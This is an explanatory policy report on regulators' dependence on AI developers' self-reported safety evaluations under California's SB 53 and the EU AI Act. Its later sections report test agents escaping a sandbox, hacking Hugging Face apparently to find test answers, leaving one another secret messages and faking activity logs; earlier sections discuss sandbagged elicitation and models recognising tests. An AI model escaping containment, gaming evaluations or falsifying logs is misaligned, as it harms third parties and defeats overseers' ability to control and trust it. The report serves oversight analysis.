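# Regulators' Reliance on AI Developers' Self-Reported Evaluations and Risk Documentation

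## How a developer's own test becomes evidence for a regulator

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests are called evaluations. The developer (EU law uses the word provider) usually designs the evaluation, runs it, interprets the result and writes the report that regulators work from. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice send a risk document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

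Much of the public evidence is in system cards, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly released model. Developers usually also have a safety framework, a standing document that explains how they assess and limit severe risks, often with the test results that should trigger stronger safeguards. Testing methods are still new. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026, it acknowledged in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

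### From a risk to a score

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little training in biology do laboratory work on a dangerous virus. The model solves 18 of 60 test tasks, or 30%. The developer's safety framework sets the threshold for concern at 50%, so the developer reports in its system card that the model scored below the threshold, and releases it.

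Two guides help explain the steps between the worry about a virus and the figure of 30%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on 23 experts to list 28 things a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a step-by-step manual for outside testers.

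The developer begins by choosing the risk and defining a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what the attacker is trying to do and which of the model's abilities would help. A beginner and a trained virologist need different kinds of help, so a test that assumes a beginner may miss what the model could do for a virologist. Readers of the system card learn which risk the developer tested, but not which risks it considered and dropped. They may also get only an outline of the threat model, because a detailed one would be useful to attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold such details for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

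The developer next chooses the tasks. No developer will test a model by having it help grow a real pathogen, so it needs a substitute, such as written questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. The format alone changes the difficulty, since a multiple-choice question limits the possible answers and can contain accidental clues. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a published set of laboratory questions, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test. But a harder test also makes a low score more likely, and a reader who does not know about the change will compare the result with the wrong numbers. Developers mostly keep the tasks private, partly because they can contain hazardous information and partly because a later model might be trained on them. Readers see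 at most an example or two, with the sensitive parts blacked out.

Elicitation is the developer's effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. More effort generally raises the score. A developer has every reason to try hard on an ordinary benchmark, where it wants a high score. On a test for dangerous abilities, however, a low score is welcome, and the developer can get one by making little effort. The reader has only the developer's description of how hard it tried.

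Safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. Suppose that in 15 of the 42 failures the model refused to answer because the developer had trained it to turn down such requests. The model then solved 18 of the 45 tasks it did not refuse, or 40%. If an attacker who bypassed the refusals would have received a correct answer every time, the score would be 33 of 60, or 55%, which should have triggered the alarm. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to state which safeguards were active and how much any refusals affected the result. Testing a version without safeguards is the obvious remedy, but that version does not always score higher. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them.

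If a developer also adjusts its prompts on the questions used for the final score, that score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks aside for the final run. A final run of 60 tasks would therefore require 200 to 300 tasks in total. If a report mentions only the 60 tasks, readers cannot tell whether the developer had separate tasks for tuning.

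The developer also chooses which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow at each task, and who marks the answers. The marker is often another AI model, which has its own biases. Chance also affects the score. For 18 successes in 60 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60), or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 42%. If the 60 tasks are a fair sample of the skill, luck is unlikely to explain a score this far below 50%. The interval doesn't account for refusals, weak prompts, or a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) is about the last of these.

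Most of the evidence on such problems is in the logs, the full record of prompts, answers and tool use. The International Network tells testers to keep and read the logs because an average score can hide the fact that a model misread its instructions or found the answers online. The developer has the logs, but readers of the system card see only the average.

The 50% threshold deserves as much attention as the score. In McCaslin and colleagues' scheme, the strongest thresholds let a tester "rule in" or "rule out" an ability with high confidence. Failure on a test that is easier than the real job is good evidence that the ability is missing, while failure on a harder test is very weak evidence. Human scores also help readers judge the threshold. Suppose that biologists with doctorates average 45% on the 60 tasks (another invented number). The developer has then set its threshold above expert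 level, and a model that scores 30% has already reached two thirds of the expert average. It also matters whether the developer chose 50% before or after it saw the score. Readers can't know this unless the developer published the threshold in advance or lodged it with a credible outsider, a practice that scientists call preregistration.

Someone then has to decide what a score of 30% means. Solving 18 of 60 written questions does not by itself show that a model gives a beginner no serious help. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists several claims that developers make from such results, including that a model lacks a worrying ability, that the safeguards are adequate and that the testing was sufficient to justify release. None of these follows from a score alone. The International Network's manual does not cover interpretation. *The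 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded in mid-2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. It gave the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Readers seldom find out whether the developer's staff disagreed about a result, or how long they had to consider it. Before some past releases they had only days or even hours, according to press reports that McCaslin and colleagues cite.

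Finally, the developer writes the report and decides what to include. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely establish from public information the precise test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers have good reasons for some omissions, such as security or trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues propose that, instead of publishing hazardous details, developers show them to an independent body, which would vouch for them in the system card. They also warn that their list covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item while describing a poor evaluation.

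The regulator now has a page with two numbers, 30% and 50%. Its staff can compare the page with the developer's own safety framework and with other developers' system cards and, where the law allows, ask questions. They do not have the model, the tasks or the logs. Verification means checking a reported claim against evidence that the developer did not select, and it would require at least some of these.

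### First, second and third parties

Product regulation has older terms for who assesses a product. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) reproduces the definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product assesses it. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product assesses it, typically a buyer. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both the provider and the users. The invented 60-task test is a first-party assessment. If a hospital group tried out the model before buying it, that would be a second-party assessment. A test by a university laboratory with no stake in the outcome would be a third-party assessment. A government institute normally counts as a third party too, though less clearly when the same government is a customer.

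The standard also distinguishes testing, which produces information, from attestation, which is a statement, after review, that the product meets a requirement. It defines an attestation by the supplier as a declaration and one by a third party as certification. A developer's statement that its model is below the threshold is therefore a declaration, even if the test behind it was good.

In AI, the label "third party" can mislead. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) points out that a consultant hired and paid by the company may carry the label without providing external oversight. The developer also usually decides whether outside testing happens at all, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes safety frameworks that promise it "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability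 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside testers often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. If the developer then chooses which of their findings to publish in its own system card, the regulator is still reading a first-party document.

### Four ways a report can mislead

In the invented case, suppose a thorough test would have given 33 successes out of 60, which is above the alarm threshold, but the developer reports 18. The developer could have reached that lower number in four ways.

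| Fault | What the developer did | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Counted 33 successes and wrote 18 | The logs |
| Selective statement | Ran the test with search tools (33) and without them (18), and reported only the second run | A complete list of runs, or a test plan lodged in advance |
| Honest error | Believed the 18, because its automated marker had rejected correct answers in unfamiliar units | Independent marking, or a repeat of the test |
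| Omission | Failed to mention that safeguards were on and that the model refused 15 tasks | A compulsory list of test conditions |

In a selective statement, the developer withholds a worse result that it already has, though everything it reports can be true. An omission leaves out information about the method and need not involve a second result or any intent.

McCaslin and colleagues cite cases of deliberate distortion in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Their AI examples are milder and mostly concern general ability. Companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their model with outdated scores from competitors. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues treated the same conduct in safety testing mainly as a future possibility.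 The motive is undisputed, though. Even *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which argues for wider use of model cards, grants that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably.

Honest errors and deceit need different remedies. A fine for lying may deter deliberate false statements, but it does nothing about an honest error, since the developer believes its own number. Errors are likely to be common where several teams test a model in a hurry before a launch. Deceit is harder to rule out. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

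### Why regulators depend on developers

Before release, the model exists only on the developer's computers, and nobody else can run it without permission. The developer also has staff who know how the model was built and which prompts bring out its abilities, and enough computing power for thousands of test runs. McCaslin and colleagues grant that developers are often best placed to interpret results because they know the full context of the system and the test. Few governments could quickly match these resources. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a state should rely entirely on its own expertise, capacity and agility when a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

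Regulators' dependence on developers' tests was also partly a choice. Leading developers were already testing their models and publishing results under voluntary commitments, including some made to the White House in 2023, and lawmakers built on these practices. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 turns existing company practice into law, and presents the statute as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. This approach creates a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether its model is too risky to release is also racing its competitors to release it. The people who run the safety tests can come under pressure to narrow them or to sign off early.

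A score of 30% can come from a weak model or a weak test, and the developer's report looks the same in both cases. A regulator that treats every such report as worthless will hold up harmless models or need a laboratory to rival the developer's. But if it accepts every report, it will eventually approve a dangerous model because the developer did not try very hard to find the danger. The regulator therefore needs a way to decide when it can act on a report it did not produce.

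## What US law makes developers report, and the first year of California's SB 53

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, although several bills are before Congress. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) groups around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, the first of its kind, took effect on January 1, 2026. It turns developers' safety promises into legal duties, but the state still learns about a model mainly from what its developer writes.

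### Who is covered, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

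Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model on investors' money may have almost no revenue and so fall below this threshold. It must still publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements and follow the whistleblower rules. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk tests, and it isn't subject to the law's civil penalty.

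Outsiders can't easily count the operations in a training run, so even who is covered depends partly on the developer's own figures. The Legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, aiming for ones that outsiders can verify.

The risk duties cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.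 The duties would probably cover the previous section's invented test of whether a model could help a beginner work with a dangerous virus, but not a test of whether a chatbot worsens its users' mental health.

### What developers have to write

SB 53 creates four kinds of document, two for the public and two for the state.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
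| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
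| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

The safety framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the Legislature left the substance open. In the invented case, the developer could have set its threshold at 50%, 70% or 90%, and the law would hold it to whichever figure it published. On the wording alone, a developer could even raise the threshold after seeing an unfavorable score, and publish the new version and its justification up to 30 days later.

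The transparency report is the document that comes closest to giving test results. Every frontier developer must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the other steps they took to follow their frameworks, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They can apparently meet this last requirement by stating that they used no outside evaluators, and if they did use any, they do not have to publish the evaluators' findings or explain what access they had.

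A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report, so developers can keep using their existing format. The law requires summaries of the assessment and its results, but it does not specify how to describe a test or require the detail on elicitation and refusals that McCaslin and colleagues ask for. A short paragraph reporting that the model scored 30%, below a threshold of 50%, might well be enough.

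Developers must provide a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, and giving it to an outside body mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. For models in internal use, large developers instead send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. The office, which normally coordinates the state's disaster response, receives these summaries and the incident reports through a confidential channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Legislature exempted the summaries and the reports from public records requests.

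The word "any" matters because, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns, a company has a reason to skip or weaken its risk assessments if it must report only the ones it carries out and no minimum standard applies. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use and requiring the developer to carry out the assessments it promises there. The amount the state receives therefore depends on the developer's own commitments.

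An incident report is even shorter. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can end up with a later deadline.

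### False statements, redactions and whistleblowers

SB 53's ban on misleading statements may do more than its reporting rules to make developers report test results accurately. The ban prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have followed their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

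The developer in the earlier example reports 18 successes out of 60, when a thorough test would have given 33. If it counted 33 and wrote 18, it broke the law. If it ran the test with and without search tools and published only the lower result, it probably broke the law too, since a true number can mislead. If its automated marker wrongly rejected correct answers, the exception would protect it, provided it was reasonable to trust the marker. The case is harder to judge if the developer never mentions that the model refused 15 of the tasks. A court would have to decide whether the summary was materially misleading without that fact, and SB 53 contains no list of test conditions to compare the summary with.

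Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of its own framework. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A case with many violations could cost more, but the law doesn't explain how to count them.

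The Attorney General would also need to find out what the developer knew. SB 53 itself gives no agency a right to inspect a model, rerun a test or read the logs. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for an investigator who has other legal powers to demand it.

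Employees are the most promising source of evidence not selected by the developer. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

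SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares a model for release and learns that colleagues weakened a test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower protection would still cover the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not for reporting a danger that may be legal. Late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

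### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not prescribe any test or passing score, and it does not bar a developer from releasing a model after a bad result. If a model crosses a threshold the developer set, the developer must do what its framework promises, which may be only a review by senior staff. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit, although the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties. California designates outside auditors under a separate law, SB 813.

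An earlier bill, SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, went further than SB 53. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required annual third-party audits of leading developers' safety practices and a means of shutting models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 was the compromise a year later.

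There is a serious case for the lighter law. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A statutory test written in 2025 might have been obsolete within months, and most large developers were already publishing frameworks that a law could build on. The Legislature found that some of them did not report consistently or fully enough, a problem that voluntary practice had not fixed. Still, rapid change is a stronger argument against a fixed test than against an audit, because an auditor can check whether a developer followed its current framework, however often the framework changes.

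Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define the term identically. They also describe the reporting duties in all three as light, with little more required than the date and a brief summary. They criticise some states for restricting how agencies may share what they learn from internal-use assessments, since the federal government would usually handle a threat to national security. Because the definition is shared, any gap in California's also exists in the other two states', though the laws may differ on other matters, such as deadlines, penalties or outside audits.

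### An early allegation against OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to keep its own safety commitments when it launched the model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so such a failure would violate state law. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

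An outside group can make this kind of complaint without access to the model, by comparing a developer's published promises with its conduct. Before 2026, the worst consequence would have been bad publicity. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty, but an allegation alone does not establish a breach. A court would first have to interpret a text the developer wrote for itself, and the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove a breach.

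The attorney general's office, which has to judge such complaints, was still building up its expertise. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that month that he was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". There is no official public count of reported incidents yet, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual figures until 2027.

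### The summer 2026 incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests in order to measure the models' full ability. It had confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access, but they escaped, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

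According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its testing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. This weakness in self-reporting differs from those that an incomplete system card creates. Even if OpenAI was fully honest, it could not have reported the break-in at the time because it did not know about it.

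OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local's summary of their late-August report, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI confined the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore weak evidence about the company's conduct, though it is good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks.

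In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had had none. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed the same kind of incident in September, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

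Reporters uncovered at least one case before the developer disclosed it. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents took over a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident or those at Anthropic and Meta. To learn about them, the public had to rely on a victim, journalists and developers that chose to disclose them.

### Why California did not require a report

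Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at the August 10 hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident.

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition lists both kinds of conduct, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

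An incident that causes no injury or damage is reportable only if a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents had arguably used deception, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They added that the evaluation exception arguably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

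KQED reads the exception differently, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statutory text supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. It excludes deception only when the evaluation was designed to bring it out, which is much narrower than excluding everything that happens during a test.

The METR and Redwood investigation strengthened the case for deception by finding that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state had given its view more than two weeks earlier, without this evidence. But the evidence does not settle whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena had judged the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase the risk somewhat, and it is a long step from this break-in to mass casualties.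 Arnold and Llerena concluded only that the law arguably did not require a report.

The developer applies this definition first, using information that the state lacks. It may take a detailed investigation to establish whether an agent deceived anyone and whether the episode signals greater danger. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports exist to provide that information, so a law should not make reporting depend on already having it. They would have developers report any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, even if it does no harm.

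The Office of Emergency Services defends a narrower scope for reporting. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." An agency that received a notice of every minor fault could miss the serious ones. That concern would justify leaving out routine bugs, but it is a poor reason to leave out an escape from a test environment into another company's systems. A report needs only a few lines, so including such cases would add little work.

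A wider definition would still have produced little detail. OpenAI's voluntary statement, published five days after Hugging Face's, contained more than the statutory form requires. Arnold and Llerena list what remained unknown, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether there had been warning signs. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and to refine the reporting rules as they learn which incidents matter.

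By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company also announced that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI paused the work under its own rules, and SB 53 would not have let the state order it to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026) treats the law's implementation as important well beyond California because the state's next steps could influence other governments.

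### Investigations under other laws

Prosecutors and consumer protection agencies could question developers without SB 53. On August 3, 2026, fifteen states sent OpenAI a letter demanding an explanation of the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

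The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can also act against false safety claims. It can investigate any unfair or deceptive business practice, without having to show that a statement concerned a catastrophic risk as California defines it. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). The commission can use a subpoena to obtain internal records that a transparency report leaves out, though opening an investigation does not mean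 it has found that either company deceived anyone.

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of its own investigation, which led to a lawsuit on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Neither law depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

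Much of the complaint concerns the gap between what OpenAI told people and what it did. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, and the incidents could vary widely in severity.

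The state says it has struggled to get answers from OpenAI even with subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to share information, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

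## What the EU makes developers document, and how it can check

The EU's AI Act lets regulators examine a developer's model as well as read what the developer writes about it. California's SB 53 gives the state no right to examine the model. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, test a model with as much access as the developer's own engineers have, order changes and impose fines. It has held these powers only since August 2, 2026.

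### Two tiers of duty

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Annex XI lists the contents of the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists what those companies must receive. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, developers of free and open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

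The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, includes a standard form for the documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what the form covers, including the model's architecture and size, intended uses, training data and energy use. Developers keep the form for at least ten years and send it to the AI Office on request. A regulator could use the form to learn how a developer trained a model, but not to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

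The second tier covers questions of that kind. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would pass that threshold in a little over a day. These duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up to which most of SB 53 doesn't apply could still face the full set of duties in Europe. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

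The low threshold could eventually spread the AI Office's attention too thinly. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall into the second tier. In a statement published with the rules in July 2025, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the definition of that tier focused on the most advanced models.

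Both sets of duties have applied since August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission released the Code on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer can comply with the Act in other ways, and signing does not create a legal presumption that it has complied. But the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and told them that it will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. Companies outside it can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

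Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. The Commission's list, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to dangerous abilities. Meta is the most prominent company that did not sign. It still has to meet Article 55, but it has not committed to the reports and outside tests that the Code describes.

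### What goes into a Model Report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model with systemic risk on the market. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

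A Model Report must contain much more than California's summary. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also give all evaluation results relevant to the risk and explain how it designed and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs.

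In the earlier invented case, the developer reported 18 successes out of 60 rather than 33. The Code would require it to include the higher-scoring run with search tools, and to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's full ability drawn out. That comparison should reveal the 15 refusals. If an automated marker had wrongly rejected 15 correct answers, a random sample of five answers would include at least one of them about 78% of the time, but someone at the AI Office would have to recognise it as correct.

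A false count is harder to catch. If the model had really solved 33 tasks, a fair sample of five answers would still contain two or fewer correct ones about 40% of the time, so the AI Office could not tell a score of 30% from one of 55% using five answers. The developer also draws the sample. The AI Office can ask for a larger one, and with enough answers it could re-mark them and estimate the score itself.

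The Code also sets standards for the tests. Testers should work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a relevant attacker would, and the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. That is far longer than the days or hours testers reportedly had before some past releases. The developer must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model. As in California, the developer still chooses its own thresholds. The Code requires it to make them measurable and justify them, but doesn't set the threshold in the invented case at 50% or 30%.

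Developers update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for calling the risk acceptable, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For their most capable models, they normally send an update at least every six months. Signatories publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside researcher may therefore find more about a given test in a voluntary system card than in what the Code requires developers to publish.

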